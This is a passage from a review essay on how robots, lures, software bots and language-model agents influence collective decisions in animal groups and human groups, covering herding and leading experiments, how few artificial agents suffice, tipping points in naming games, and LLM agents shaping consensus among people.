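Storms and colleagues consider this comparison conservative because flocks came back sooner at the airbase even though it manages its land to be unattractive to birds. That is a fair point, but the places, years and observers all differed. The longer times are also puzzling because the team describes checking each field every half hour for up to two hours, which can't directly show that a typical flock stayed away for three or four. Unless the team made later checks that it doesn't describe, those medians are extrapolations. The evidence that the RobotFalcon clears fields quickly is much stronger than the evidence that it keeps them clear for half a day.

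Clearing a field is also easier than Rover's task, because any direction will do. In *A robotic falcon induces similar collective escape responses in different bird species*, Storms, Carere and colleagues (2024) studied how the flocks moved during the same chases. Turning together made up 49–64% of the responses, bunching up 20–27%, and splitting 10–12%. A herder could use the first two, but would lose part of the flock in a split. When the RobotFalcon dived at starlings, they burst outwards and then split more often than expected by chance. As with the egrets, a pilot trying to guide a flock should probably press it from a distance and not attack.

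These responses are also evidence that the birds were not each fleeing separately. The flocks made about nine collective manoeuvres a minute when the RobotFalcon chased them and two and a half when the drone did. Starlings chased by the RobotFalcon made about as many manoeuvres per chase as starlings hunted by wild peregrines did in 46 hunts over Rome. Storms and colleagues take this as a sign that the starlings saw the RobotFalcon as a real predator, although the Roman birds were gathering to roost and the Dutch ones were feeding.

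### Leading when possible, herding when necessary

Herding requires animals that flee and leading requires animals that follow, but real groups may contain both. Strömbom and colleagues simulated 46 animals, each of which either fled the machine or followed it. Followers obeyed the same equation as the fleeing animals, except that the arrow $\hat{s}$ pointed towards the machine. The researchers varied the share of followers in steps of a tenth, ran 100 simulations for each share, and compared three programmes.

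| Programme | When it delivered the whole group |
|---|---|
| Herding only | Only when every animal fled |
| Leading only | Only when every animal followed |
| Switching between the two | With every mixture |

In a mixed group, herding fails because the followers approach the machine and prevent it from staying behind the flock, and leading fails because the other animals don't follow. The switching programme tracks only the nearest animal. If that animal is approaching, the machine heads straight for the target and its followers come along. If not, it gathers the animals and drives them. The programme doesn't need data on which animals are followers or how many there are of each type.

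The programme also coped with animals that switched between following and fleeing. When each animal had a 1% chance of switching at every step, the machine still delivered all of them within the limit of 6,000 steps. With much faster switching it needed more time, averaging around 20,000 steps in the slowest cases.

All of these results come from simulations in which the machine knows where every animal is. The smallest mixture contained about four or five followers on average, so the results don't show whether a single follower could defeat a herding robot. The paper also doesn't explain why followers already brought to the target stay there when the machine goes back for the others, since an imprinted chick would presumably go back with it.

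The larger gap is that the model has no indifferent animals. Over a third of PoulBot's chicks neither followed nor fled, and a machine that can only lead or drive may be unable to steer such animals. If they stay close to their companions, the companions may bring them along, but the chick experiments left this question open.

### Habituation and the cost of fear

Animals often stop fleeing from a threat that never hurts them. This habituation is the main practical objection to herding by fear. The Royal Netherlands Air Force deals with it by alternating distress calls and fireworks. Storms and colleagues found no sign of it in three months of chasing flocks with the RobotFalcon. The birds took flight at the same distance from the robot at the end as at the beginning. However, the researchers could not recognise individual birds, so they may have been frightening new arrivals each time. This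 uncertainty hardly matters for an airport where new birds keep arriving, but it matters a great deal for a farmer with the same animals every day, and the team suggests testing resident birds such as domestic pigeons.

Strömbom and colleagues suggest that a machine could get round the problem by switching between leading and herding. Animals may find such a machine harder to get used to, and those that lose their fear might learn to follow it. The first idea is untested. The second has some support from chicks, which approach an imprinted object more as it becomes familiar, so a robot they have imprinted on gains influence with exposure. But an animal that has stopped being afraid of a machine may ignore it.

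Another objection is that herding relies on a fear response, which Strömbom and colleagues accept can cause stress and raise the risk of injury. Fear can also do harm later, as it did to the mosquitofish that lost weight weeks after meeting a robotic predator. The RobotFalcon's team could not follow individual birds, so it can't rule out similar effects.

The usual defense of chasing birds with robots is that the alternatives are worse. Airports also shoot birds, lasers can blind them, and collisions with birds killed more than 450 people in military aviation alone during the last century. Wild starlings have to escape from falcons anyway, and they reacted to the RobotFalcon much as they did to a real one. A single chase may therefore fall within the limit that Schmickl and colleagues set for their bees, which is no more stress than an animal experiences in normal life. But one claimed advantage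 of the RobotFalcon is that it can fly more often than a live falcon, and repeated chases could exceed that limit.

This reply is weaker for livestock, because a farmer has gentler options. A herding machine can at least frighten animals as little as possible. Rover retreated once the ducks were near the goal, and Vaughan and colleagues proposed that it should also back away whenever the flock split, since separation stresses animals that live in groups. Mild avoidance may even benefit the animals. The Counter's *The world’s first autonomous poultry robot gives farmers a new reason* describes a wheeled robot that roams barns of a thousand or more chickens and gets them to exercise by making them back away.

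Leading avoids the fear but has other risks. PoulBot's chicks crowded so close that the engineers had to add a bumper to keep their toes out of the tracks. They also programmed the robot to reverse if it tilted, in case it was climbing over a sleeping chick. Following a machine can also be good for a bird. In *Influence of a mobile robot on the spatial behaviour of quail chicks*, chicks that grew up with a heated moving robot later showed better spatial abilities than chicks raised with a heater that stayed still. But the quail that cried when they lost their robot, even with another chick beside them, had become attached to it, and a farmer might switch such a robot off at the end of the day.

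## How few robots were enough

One robot drove a dozen ducks across an arena, four influenced twelve cockroaches, and two painted replicas led shoals of eight sticklebacks. Each result shows only that this number of robots was enough in that experiment. To find the smallest number that works, researchers also have to show that a smaller number fails, which few have tried to do.

### The experiments side by side

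The share in the table is the artificial agents' fraction of the whole group. It means little for predators and heated devices, which don't join the group.

| Animals and study | Live animals | Artificial agents | Route | Without the agents' influence | With it | Number of agents varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cockroaches, Halloy and colleagues | 12 | 4 (25%) | Joining | Light shelter in 27% of decisions | About 60% | No |
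| Sticklebacks choosing a refuge, Ward and colleagues | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | 1 to 3 heading the same way (11–75%) | Joining | No preferred side | Groups of 4 and 8 followed two replicas, but not clearly one | Yes |
| Sticklebacks finding food, Ward and colleagues | 1, 2, 4 or 8 | 1 or 2 (11–67%) | Joining | 47% of fish in groups of 8 reached the food | 66% with one replica, 77% with two | Yes |
| Sticklebacks with Robofish | 10 | 1 (9%) | Joining | Left the refuge quickly | Left as quickly, then turned with the robot | No |
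| Zebrafish in a ring, Bonnet and colleagues | 3 | 3 (50%) | Joining | Each direction half the time | Robots' direction significantly more often | No |
| Zebrafish in a ring, Papaspyros and colleagues | 5 | 1 (17%) | Joining | Each direction half the time | Robot's direction about 65% of the time | No |
| Zebrafish in two rooms, Chemtob and colleagues | 4 | 1 or 2 (20% or 33%) | Joining | Equal time in each room | 45% against 31% with one, 63% against 18% with two | Yes |
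| Rummy-nose tetras, Shibayama and Kawashima | 3, 5 or 8 | 2 to 4 images (20–57%) | Joining | Guidance score near 0 | 0.06 to 0.17 | Partly |
| Day-old honeybees, Schmickl and colleagues | 12 | 2 heated devices | Surroundings | Weak majorities on one side | Strong majorities | No |
| Honeybee foragers, Michelsen and colleagues | A colony | 1 dancing model | Joining | An eighth of recruits in each direction, if by chance | About 80% in the signalled direction | No |
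| Domestic chicks, Gribovskiy and colleagues | 6 | 1 (14%) | Joining | Chicks not imprinted on the robot stayed by the walls | Imprinted groups followed it | No |
| Ducks, Vaughan and colleagues | 12 | 1 | Herding | About 4 m from the goal, if settling at random | 2.27 m | No |
| Wild birds on farmland, Storms and colleagues | Whole flocks | 1 | Herding | 15% of fields clear after five minutes | 100% | No |

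Apart from the bee colony, no group containing lures had more than 16 members. Lures mostly made up between a sixth and a half of the group, but among the sticklebacks they made up from about a tenth to three quarters. Eight of the thirteen experiments offered two options. Nine used only one number of agents, so they can't isolate the effect of number. The tetra experiment can't either, because the number of images changed together with their arrangement.

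Testing different numbers of robots doesn't reveal a threshold if the smallest number already works. One replica raised the share of sticklebacks reaching the food, and one robot that stayed put made zebrafish linger in its room, so neither experiment shows that more than one was needed. Only in the refuge maze did a smaller number apparently fail and a larger one succeed, and that failure is doubtful because the test could easily have missed a weak effect.

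So the animal experiments give upper limits on how many robots are needed, and at most one lower limit. The herding experiments used one robot, the smallest possible number, and the open question is how large a flock it can move.

### What a small number can hide

A few robots can have as much influence as many animals by staying in place longer. The cockroach robots found shelters faster than the insects and stayed much longer. At the rates Halloy and colleagues measured, before any cluster forms, four robots that prefer light provide as much company under the light shelter as about fifty cockroaches with the same preference would. If a robot is only a third as effective as a cockroach at keeping another cockroach in a shelter, as the leaving rates suggest, the figure drops to about seventeen. Both figures are rough estimates, and the advantage shrinks as clusters grow, but the robots made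 up a quarter of the group and clearly had much more than a quarter of the early influence.

A lure can also be more noticeable than an animal. *Motion cues tune social influence in shoaling fish* (Lemasson, Tanner and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which single zebrafish saw virtual silhouettes. Some silhouettes moved together as leaders, and the rest were distractors. The fish followed leaders that were much faster than the distractors, whatever proportion of the silhouettes were leaders. Lemasson and colleagues describe this as an optomotor response, a reflex of swimming along with a moving scene, so it may not depend on the fish seeing the silhouettes as companions.

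The robot in Butail, Bartolini and Porfiri (2013), *Collective Response of Zebrafish Shoals to a Free-Swimming Robotic Fish*, had exaggerated colours and the proportions of a fertile female. Its speed affected how far apart the zebrafish swam, and its presence slowed the whole group, so one robot was enough to change the shoal's movements considerably. But the small fish images hardly moved the tetras, and a poor lure may influence a group less than one live animal would. In that case, an experiment would overestimate how many live dissenters are needed to sway the group.

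Some groups had little preference for the robots to overcome. In the plain ring, for example, the fish had no preferred direction. The evidence that a few robots are enough is weaker where the animals did have a preference. Four robots moved the cockroaches towards a shelter that was only slightly lighter than the one they preferred, and that they sometimes chose without robots. Two or more replicas got larger groups of sticklebacks past a model perch only in a minority of cases. Three robots among three zebrafish made no clear difference when a striped drum gave the fish a preference.

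Many controllers also used information that no member of the group has. In the zebrafish ring, a camera recorded every fish 15 times a second, and the robots' controller averaged the directions of the whole shoal. When several virtual fish swam among the tetras, a program sorted the live fish into clusters and matched the virtual fish to them in the way that minimised the total distance. *Zebrafish Adjust Their Behavior in Response to an Interactive Robotic Predator* describes an earlier system in which a robotic arm could move a replica in three dimensions to keep it as close as possible to one fish. Staying close is an advantage if fish respond mostly to their nearest neighbour, as they did with Robofish.

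Tracking can't fully explain why so few robots were enough. The cockroach robots sensed only what was within a few centimetres, the towed replicas sensed nothing, and the virtual fish steered weakly even though they were well informed. But a robot in a pond would have to carry its own sensors, and nobody knows whether the same number of robots would be enough there.

Finally, a small number of robots can be enough partly because the animals have only two options. Schmickl and colleagues note that two-option tests are extremely common in behavioural science because the outcome is easy to measure. These tests also make steering easier, since an undecided group ends up where the robot wants half the time anyway, and an animal in a ring can move in only two directions.

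Offering animals only two options may be less artificial than it looks. In *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, a zebrafish following three virtual fish made two successive choices, each between two options. If a robot raised a group's chance of following it from 50% to 65% at each split, the group's chance of reaching a target two splits away would rise from 25% to 42%, so the group would still usually end up elsewhere. The dancing model is the only lure in the table that had to compete with an open landscape. Its recruits read the direction well, but only a handful of the whole colony flew out.

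### Few trials and familiar animals

If each trial records one choice, 20 trials will detect an 80:20 split about four times out of five, but detecting a 65:35 split as reliably takes about 85 trials. Experiments that record how a group spends half an hour get more information from each run, but with eight runs per condition they reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or more. That three robots did not overcome the striped drum is therefore weak evidence that three were too few.

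Small samples also make the successful results less reliable. With 22 decisions in each condition, the cockroach experiment had at best a 60% chance of detecting a true shift from 27% to 60%. Experiments this small tend to reach significance when chance has exaggerated the effect, so the real shift may well be smaller than the one observed. Single trials also matter at this sample size, and the paper's supplement counts them inconsistently. It reports 20 and 28 clear choices between identical shelters, but the counts for each shelter add up to 19 and 27.

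Halloy and colleagues used each cockroach once, and Schmickl and colleagues did the same with their bees. The zebrafish, however, were reused. A stock of 100 supplied 46 runs with one robot and five fish, so a fish took part more than twice on average. Ijspeert, Mondada and colleagues (2026) report in *Swimming with robots* that guppies learn to anticipate a robot's movements over repeated encounters, which suggests that a fish on its third run isn't equivalent to a new one.

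Reusing fish also weakens the evidence. The four trials of each condition in the main tetra experiment used overlapping groups of fish. If the results of any two of these trials correlated at 0.5, the four would carry only as much information as 1.6 independent trials. Comparing two programmes on the same fish can still be fair, but the results may not hold for other fish. The refuge maze experiment has a similar problem with its replicas. All twelve came from a mould of a single fish, so strictly the experiment measured how sticklebacks respond to copies of that fish.

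Counting papers would overestimate how often these effects have been replicated, because several papers describe the same animals. Schmickl and colleagues credit all three of their fish data sets and two of their four bee experiments to earlier papers. In the bee experiments, the groups of 15 that chose between 32°C and 36°C match the groups in the airflow experiment in size, temperatures and number of repetitions, and seem to be the same runs until the air came on. The two RobotFalcon papers also report the same chases.

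### What controls and models settle

The controls in these experiments largely rule out other causes. Ward and colleagues randomised which arm the replicas took. Papaspyros and colleagues kept the lure the same and changed only its programme, so the different results for the obeying, imposing and alternating robots must come from how the robots behaved. The foraging sticklebacks also responded more to two replicas than to one, which would be an odd coincidence if the replicas had no effect. There is no reasonable doubt that artificial agents changed what at least some of these groups did, but a control without robots can't show whether half as many robots would have had the same effect.

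A model could fill that gap if it correctly described how much one robot influences a group. The cockroach model comes closest, because its constants came from individual insects and robots, but it matches the real groups less closely than it first appears. Simulated cockroaches without robots settled under one of two identical shelters in 90% of three-hour runs, compared with about 65% of real groups. Halloy and colleagues attributed part of the difference to the insects' stress during the first half hour and shortened the simulations to two and a half hours, which lowered the figure to 75%. The remaining difference was not significant in a chi-square test. For mixed groups the figures were close, at 90% and 93%. Those simulations were apparently not shortened, although the cockroaches in the mixed groups had the same stressful start.

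Groups can behave alike even when their members behave differently. Cazenille, Bredeche and Halloy (2016), in *Automated optimisation of multi-level models of collective behaviour in a mixed society*, used an evolutionary algorithm to tune simulated cockroaches and robots until they reproduced the equations from the 2007 experiment. Simulated groups of 45 cockroaches and five robots behaved like groups of 50 cockroaches. The algorithm found many settings that fitted, and some produced individuals that behaved very differently. The robots were imitating the insects rather than steering them, and the target was the earlier model, so the match is no new evidence about live cockroaches.

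Schmickl and colleagues fitted equations of nearly the same form to bees, fish and a bean shoot growing towards lamps. In the bean model, the term used for social influence among the animals represents cells on opposite sides of the stem pushing against one another. Because equations of this form can fit such different systems, a good fit is little evidence of whether the animals were copying one another. The simulated groups of bees also varied much less than the real ones. A model that matches the typical group but underestimates the variation between groups will give overly certain estimates of how often a minority succeeds, and any threshold for how many robots are enough depends on those estimates.

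### What recent reviews conclude

Ijspeert and colleagues counted 292 papers that used robots to study fish biology, only 68 of which (23%) used closed-loop control. Of the 103 papers on interactions between robots and fish, 31% used it. These figures are approximate, because the reviewers had ChatGPT sort the papers, mostly from titles and abstracts, and then checked samples by hand.

They conclude that closed-loop experiments are underused and essential for studying feedback between animals. They also argue that a robot should be tested by whether live fish respond to it as they would to another fish, on measures chosen beforehand. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither would by itself show how many robots are enough. The stickleback studies, which varied the number of replicas the most, used unresponsive replicas.

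The review's six main questions about schooling include which neighbours influence a fish most and how hunger, stress and habituation change a group, but not how many robots are needed to steer a shoal. The review also treats Robofish as proof that robots can effectively influence collective decisions, which is too strong a conclusion from an experiment in which groups of ten followed a turn. It suggests that robots might one day guide wild schools away from oil spills, but no experiment in the table comes near that scale.

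The 2025 review by Papadopoulou and colleagues separates one-way from two-way interaction. This distinction helps in reading the table, because a replica on a line is a different kind of minority from a robot that gives way to the shoal. Horsevad and colleagues offer a practical reason why the robot groups stay small. Teams of robots are expensive and hard to maintain, and it is difficult to get quantitative, reproducible results from them.

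### How to measure a threshold

The refuge maze is a good place to start because trials are short and the replicas are cheap. Researchers could test shoals of 8 and 16 sticklebacks with zero, one, two or four replicas heading for the same refuge. If the replicas' share of the group matters, two among 8 fish should have the same effect as four among 16, since both are a fifth of the group. If their number matters, two replicas should have the same effect in either shoal. In some trials, equal numbers of replicas should go down both arms, which enlarges the group without pushing it either way.

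Running each combination 40 times would take 320 trials and 3,840 fish, counting a fish each time it is used. Ward and colleagues used roughly 3,200 by the same count in their 2008 study, so this is feasible. Each shoal should count as one data point, scored only on its live members, and the replicas should be casts of several different fish. If the researchers must reuse fish, they should record which ones swam together and account for this in the analysis.

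Experiments should plot how often the shoal follows the replicas against the number of replicas. If the threshold were just the smallest number with a statistically significant effect, it would fall as more trials were run. The curve would also show whether a threshold exists, since a group whose members simply copy one another responds a little to any committed minority.

Once the researchers know the curve, they could use the number of robots at which it is steepest and change one thing at a time, for example by making the replicas faster, darkening one refuge so that the fish prefer it, or adding a third arm. They could better test persistence in cockroaches, by comparing robots as persistent as the originals with robots that keep to the insects' own rates. Robots that use only their own sensors could then compete with robots that receive data from an overhead camera.

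Finally, live dissenters should replace the robots in some of the groups. *Parasite-infected sticklebacks increase the risk-taking behaviour of uninfected group members* shows one way to do this, by varying how many fish in a shoal are infected and therefore bolder. Comparing how many live dissenters and how many robots produce the same effect would show how many animals one robot is equivalent to. Halloy and colleagues had to assume that one robot was equivalent to one animal. Without measuring this, we can't infer much about animals from a threshold for robots.

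## Artificial agents in human groups

No one has yet compared robots with live dissenters in fish. The comparison is easier with people, because an experimenter can ask someone to disagree. Researchers have planted a few informed or stubborn people in groups, and the results are a baseline for experiments that plant software instead.

### A few people who know the way

*Consensus decision making in human crowds* (Dyer, Ioannou and colleagues) tested the movement models on people. Groups of eight started in the middle of a circle ten metres wide, with the numbers 1 to 16 spaced around its edge. Uninformed people got a slip of paper telling them to stay with the group, and informed people got one telling them to go to a certain number without leaving the group. Nobody was allowed to talk or gesture, and everyone hid their slip, so people didn't know whether anyone else had a target.

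One informed person was enough to bring a group of eight close to the target. Adding a second made no significant difference to accuracy, which was already high, although groups with two informed people reached the edge faster than groups with none. Dyer and colleagues then gave some people one target and others the opposite one. The larger side won in 15 of 20 groups when it was three against two, and in 10 of 12 when it was four against two. When two pairs competed, the pair that had started closer together was more likely to win. One extra informed person therefore often decided where all eight people went, much as the simulations of animal groups predicted.

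The followers in this experiment were unusually willing, since their only instruction was to stay with the others. The leaders also weren't quite anonymous, because they glanced over their shoulders and some walked backwards towards the target while facing the group. *Leadership in Moving Human Groups* (Boos, Pritz and colleagues, 2014) removed such cues by using a virtual field where players could see only how nearby players moved. An informed minority still led the majority to its goal.

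Dyer's team later tested a crowd of 200, and Wu and Sun (2014) report the results in *Computer Simulation of Leadership, Consensus Decision Making and Collective Behaviour in Humans*.

| Informed people | Time taken | Share of the crowd that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (2.5%) | 222 seconds | 5% |
| 10 (5%) | 250 seconds | 89% |
| 20 (10%) | 75 seconds | 100% |

A smaller share was enough in the larger group, as the movement models predict, but the number needed rose from one to somewhere between five and ten. In the simplified calculation for moving animals, five leaders should keep a group of any size on course, though slowly, as long as the group never splits. With five informed people, only about ten people arrived, so the five probably walked off with a few neighbours. The instructions allowed this because they asked people to stay within an arm's length of another person, which a breakaway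 group of ten can do. Dyer's team called these findings anecdotal because they had only one crowd. Wu and Sun's simulations broadly agree with the findings at 5% and 10% but didn't cover 2.5%.

### A convention that tips at about a quarter

Unlike walkers told to stick together, who have no view of their own to give up, the groups in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) had already settled on a convention when a committed minority challenged it. The researchers put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random, showed both the same photograph of a face and asked each to type a name for it. Players earned ten cents if the names matched and lost ten if they didn't. They saw their partner's answer and then met someone else. Every group soon settled on one name.

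Then a few confederates of the experimenters all began typing one different name and kept to it until the end. Players could not tell the confederates from other players.

In the five groups with minorities below 25% (the largest was 21%), an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the other five groups, the minority made up 25% to 31%, and most of the other players switched every time. In one pair of groups of equal size, the group with one more confederate switched and the other did not. If the size of the minority made no difference, the chance that the five successes would be exactly the five groups with larger minorities would be 1 in 252. This is good evidence for a tipping point, but its position is less certain because the experiment covered only ten groups and one type of task. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% isn't a universal value.

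Their model helps to explain why the figure is so far above the 10% of the naming game. Centola and colleagues, in the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, change only one rule of that game. A member doesn't pick at random from the names it knows, but uses the one it has heard most often in its last 12 turns as a listener. Let $C$ be the committed share and $b$ the share of the whole group using the new name. The group comes to rest when

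$$b = C + (1 - C)\,f(b)$$

where $f(b)$ is the chance that the new name was the commoner one among the last 12 heard, counting a tie as half. This chance is small when few people use the new name. At $b = 0.25$ it is about 3%. With $C$ at 21%, the equation holds at $b \approx 0.227$, so the minority recruits about 2% of the others and stalls. The equation has a stalling point like this for every $C$ up to 24.2%. For anything larger, the only solution is $b = 1$, and everybody switches. Centola and colleagues' simulations of large groups tip at the same 24.2%.

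The threshold depends on how many turns members remember and how much they prefer the new name. If they remember only their last four turns, a minority of a little over 10% is enough, and if they remember a hundred, it takes about 40%. If the new name also pays twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% can win. Centola and colleagues chose a memory of 12 turns because it predicted about 80% of the choices that real players made.

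People don't always copy one another this steeply. Researchers have classed gaze-following in crowds as a quorum response, but National Geographic's *What are you looking at?* reports that experiments led by Iain Couzin found weaker copying than earlier work had suggested, and no tipping point. The biologist Andy King wondered whether one would appear if the people looking up had something to look at. Unlike players in the naming game, who lose money by disagreeing, passers-by lose nothing by not looking up.

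### Three slightly random bots

*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) describes the best-known experiment with software agents. Unlike confederates, these agents had no outcome to promote. The researchers recruited 4,000 people online for a colouring game on networks of 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple, could change at any time, and saw only the colours of their direct neighbours. The group had five minutes to reach a colouring in which no two linked players had the same colour, and everyone earned more the sooner that happened.

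A group can get stuck even when everyone plays sensibly. If your three neighbours show green, orange and purple, any colour you choose will clash with one of them. If the neighbour you clash with is in the same position, neither of you can do better by changing colour, and the clash stays until somebody makes a move that looks like a mistake.

In some games, three bots took the places of three people, making up 15% of the group. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot switched colour if that reduced its clashes and otherwise kept its colour. Some bots also picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. Shirado and Christakis placed the bots in the positions with the most links, in those with the fewest, or in any position. The three levels of randomness and three placements made nine combinations, with 20 games each. They also ran 30 games with only people.

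Groups without bots solved 20 of their 30 games, with a median time of 232 seconds. Groups whose bots had 10% noise and central positions solved 17 of 20, with a median of 103 seconds. None of the other eight combinations of noise and position differed significantly from the groups without bots.

The amount of noise mattered because the bots had to undo some choices without disrupting the rest. Central bots with no noise reduced the number of clashes, but the unresolvable ones lasted longer, and the people around these bots became less inclined to try odd colours. At 30% noise, one of the three bots chose a colour at random about every 1.7 seconds. Unresolvable clashes ended sooner, but new ones kept appearing, and even players at the edge of the network became erratic. At 10% noise, a random choice came about every five seconds, which was often enough to break up stuck clashes and still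 left neighbours time to settle again. Central players became more experimental and those at the edge less so, and clashes between people with no link to a bot also ended faster. Bots with few links had little effect on the network at any noise level.

The one significant result is weaker evidence than it seems, because with nine comparisons a p-value of 0.015 or less turns up by chance about one time in eight. Two other results support it. A single test across all ten kinds of game also found a difference (p = 0.024), and in the games without bots, groups did best when their best-connected players made an intermediate number of wrong-looking moves. Groups with the bots also did about as well as groups in which three central positions were fixed from the start at colours from a known solution, which no player could have known. The bots helped most in networks with few solutions.

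Players in these games didn't know that there were bots. In a further experiment with 340 people, the players did know, and the groups finished in about the same time. In the main experiment, the noisier the bots were, the less satisfied players were with their neighbours, although the slightly noisy bots helped them.

### One bot that rearranges ties

*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) studies a game in which, unlike in the colouring game, players' interests conflict. Sixteen people in a network played 30 rounds. In each round, a player could pay five cents per neighbour to give every neighbour ten cents, or pay nothing. The software also offered a few randomly chosen players the chance to make or break a tie. Without bots, the share of people who paid fell from 65% to 36%.

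The researchers added 16 bots, each linked to a different person. Neither bots that always paid nor bots that copied what their person had done in the previous round stopped the decline. Other bots always paid and also offered their person a chance to change ties. The researchers ran each version in eight groups.

| What the bots offered | Share paying at the start | Share paying at the end |
|---|---|---|
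| No bots | 65% | 36% |
| A tie to make or break, chosen at random | 67% | 68% |
| A new tie to someone who had paid | 70% | 32% |
| A chance to drop someone who hadn't paid | 60% | 79% |

If a player who pays has six neighbours, four of whom also pay, the player spends 30 cents and receives 40, gaining 10. Without the two who don't pay, the player spends 20 and still receives 40, gaining 20. Dropping them makes paying worthwhile and leaves them with fewer people to exploit. Offering everyone new ties to people who pay has the opposite effect, because it also gives the players who don't pay new neighbours to exploit.

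Shirado and Christakis then tried groups of 17 that included a single bot with five ties. The bot dropped anyone who hadn't paid and linked to someone who had. It suggested that people who paid cut off a neighbour who didn't or, if all their neighbours paid, add another who did. Cooperation was clearly higher than in the groups without bots (p < 0.001). By the later rounds, the bot was mostly suggesting new ties, which had failed when the 16 bots did it from the start, and it had moved to the edge of the network.

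This is a small share, but the bot changed the group by changing who met whom, much as a heated floor changes where bees rest. It didn't work as a minority does, and it never outnumbered or outlasted anyone. Extra offers chosen at random had been enough to keep cooperation steady in the first experiment, but the researchers didn't test a single bot that made random offers, so some of the effect may come from giving people more chances to move.

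People playing with the single bot didn't know it was a bot. Shirado and Christakis tested disclosure only with the 16 bots that suggested dropping people. In that test, players knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them, and cooperation still rose.

### Conventions among language models

All of these bots followed a few fixed rules. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, read and write text, so they can take part in a group much as a person does. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of these models, with no human participants, play a naming game much like Centola's.

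One experiment tested four models, three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each population used only one model, and most had 24 agents. The software paired agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list. Agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's instructions included its last five rounds but did not mention that it belonged to a population. Every population still agreed on one letter, most within about 15 rounds.

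Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had no preference in their first round. With the letters Q and M, a preference appeared in the third round. One version of Llama chose M 55% of the time after playing Q and meeting M, then playing M and meeting Q. After the mirror-image history, an unbiased agent would choose Q 55% of the time, but this one chose Q only 15% of the time. Small asymmetries like this compound until nearly every population ends on the same letter.

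Ashery and colleagues then let a population settle on one letter and added committed agents, which always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to flip the group ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%. Fewer were needed when the model was biased against the settled letter than when it was biased towards it. Populations of one Llama version abandoned the letter they were biased against without any committed agents.

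This wide range has a familiar explanation, since the threshold in Centola and colleagues' model also falls below 10% when the members stand to gain from the new name. So a tipping point measured in one population of models doesn't apply to another model or another pair of words, let alone to people. The set-up was also artificial, since the instructions asked each model to predict a player's next move and the software treated the prediction as the move.

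### Language models among people

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put language models into groups of people and varied the share of models in each group. Few of the animal experiments varied the share of robots. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random and showed them the same abstract shape, made of geometric tiles. Each member wrote a description, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. A group's consensus strength is the average similarity of its members' descriptions in the last round.

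| Agents' share of the group | Consensus strength | Who moved further towards the other's wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 | – |
| 12.5% | 0.75 | Agents, but not significantly |
| 33.3% | 0.53 | People |
| 50% | 0.59 | People |
| 75% | 0.725 | People |

A few agents helped people agree, but agents hindered agreement when they made up a third or half of the group. At three quarters, the group agreed again, this time on what the agents favored. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in agreement to a split into two camps, neither of which fully adapted to the other.

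The dip may be partly due to chance. The 12.5% condition had three agents, so 24 members in all, and the reported statistics for the other mixed conditions also fit 24 members each. Each share of agents was therefore tested on either one group of 24 or a few smaller ones, and with so few groups, random differences between runs could produce a dip. The very small p-values (the largest z-score is above 12) don't rule this out, because they were probably calculated by treating many descriptions from the same group as independent.

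The change in content is harder to attribute to chance. In the 12.5% condition, 80% of the final descriptions compared the shape to something from real life, and typical words were "rabbit" and "sit". In the 75% condition, 5% of them did, and typical words were "triangle" and "asymmetrical". People left to themselves don't usually shift towards geometric descriptions, so the agents almost certainly caused the change.

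The agents also had disproportionate influence, supplying 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary while making up a third of the group. They all ran the same model, so they described the shape in similar terms before interacting with anyone, and they changed their wording less than people did. A person who heard "triangle" from three agents was hearing the same model each time. The replica sticklebacks had a similar advantage because one motor moved them all together.

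Chen and colleagues also varied how stubborn the agents were in groups where agents made up a third of the members. Agents instructed to keep their own wording lowered consensus by a further 10%, but had more than twice as much influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, relative to their influence on the words. Agents instructed to adopt their partners' wording left consensus about the same and lost influence. In the movement models, very stubborn animals risk splitting the group. Nobody could leave this game, so stubbornness led to disagreement instead.

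A weaker model had much less effect. When agents running a version about a fifth of the size made up a third of the group, consensus was 0.725, higher than in the group without agents. Both versions date from 2025. Stronger models might have a larger effect or adapt better to the people around them, but two models are too few to tell.

People were paired anonymously, so they had to guess whether a partner was an agent. They were slower to adopt wording from partners they thought were AI, but adopted it anyway as the agents' wording came to dominate the group. In the colouring game, knowing about the bots made no difference, but players there only had to avoid a neighbour's colour, not adopt someone else's words.

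*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment on a game in which a group must contribute to a common cause or face a shared risk. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants had an agent play for them, but the gain was smaller when people and agents played in the same group.

### An assistant in the discussion

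A language model can also join a group as a facilitator, with no vote. Two experiments have tested this on hidden profiles, tasks in which the facts that favour the best option are scattered among the members. Suppose three people are hiring. All three know the same two strengths of candidate A. Candidate B has three strengths, but each person knows a different one. Everyone therefore arrives preferring A, and the group chooses A unless the members pool what they know.

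In Alsobay (2025), *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no facilitator, some got one message urging them to share information, some had a human facilitator and some had OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o got the quietest members to take part more, and its groups shared more information. Neither GPT-4o nor the human facilitators significantly improved the groups' final choices. Alsobay suggests that sharing rose by too little to overcome the groups' bias towards what everyone already knew.

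*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) had a different result. 138 groups of three tried to choose the best job candidate by online chat. Some groups had no help, some had a model that messaged the whole group, and others had a model that messaged each member privately. The model didn't know which candidate was best. Without a model, 33% of groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 57% with one. With so few groups, the true gain could be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points.

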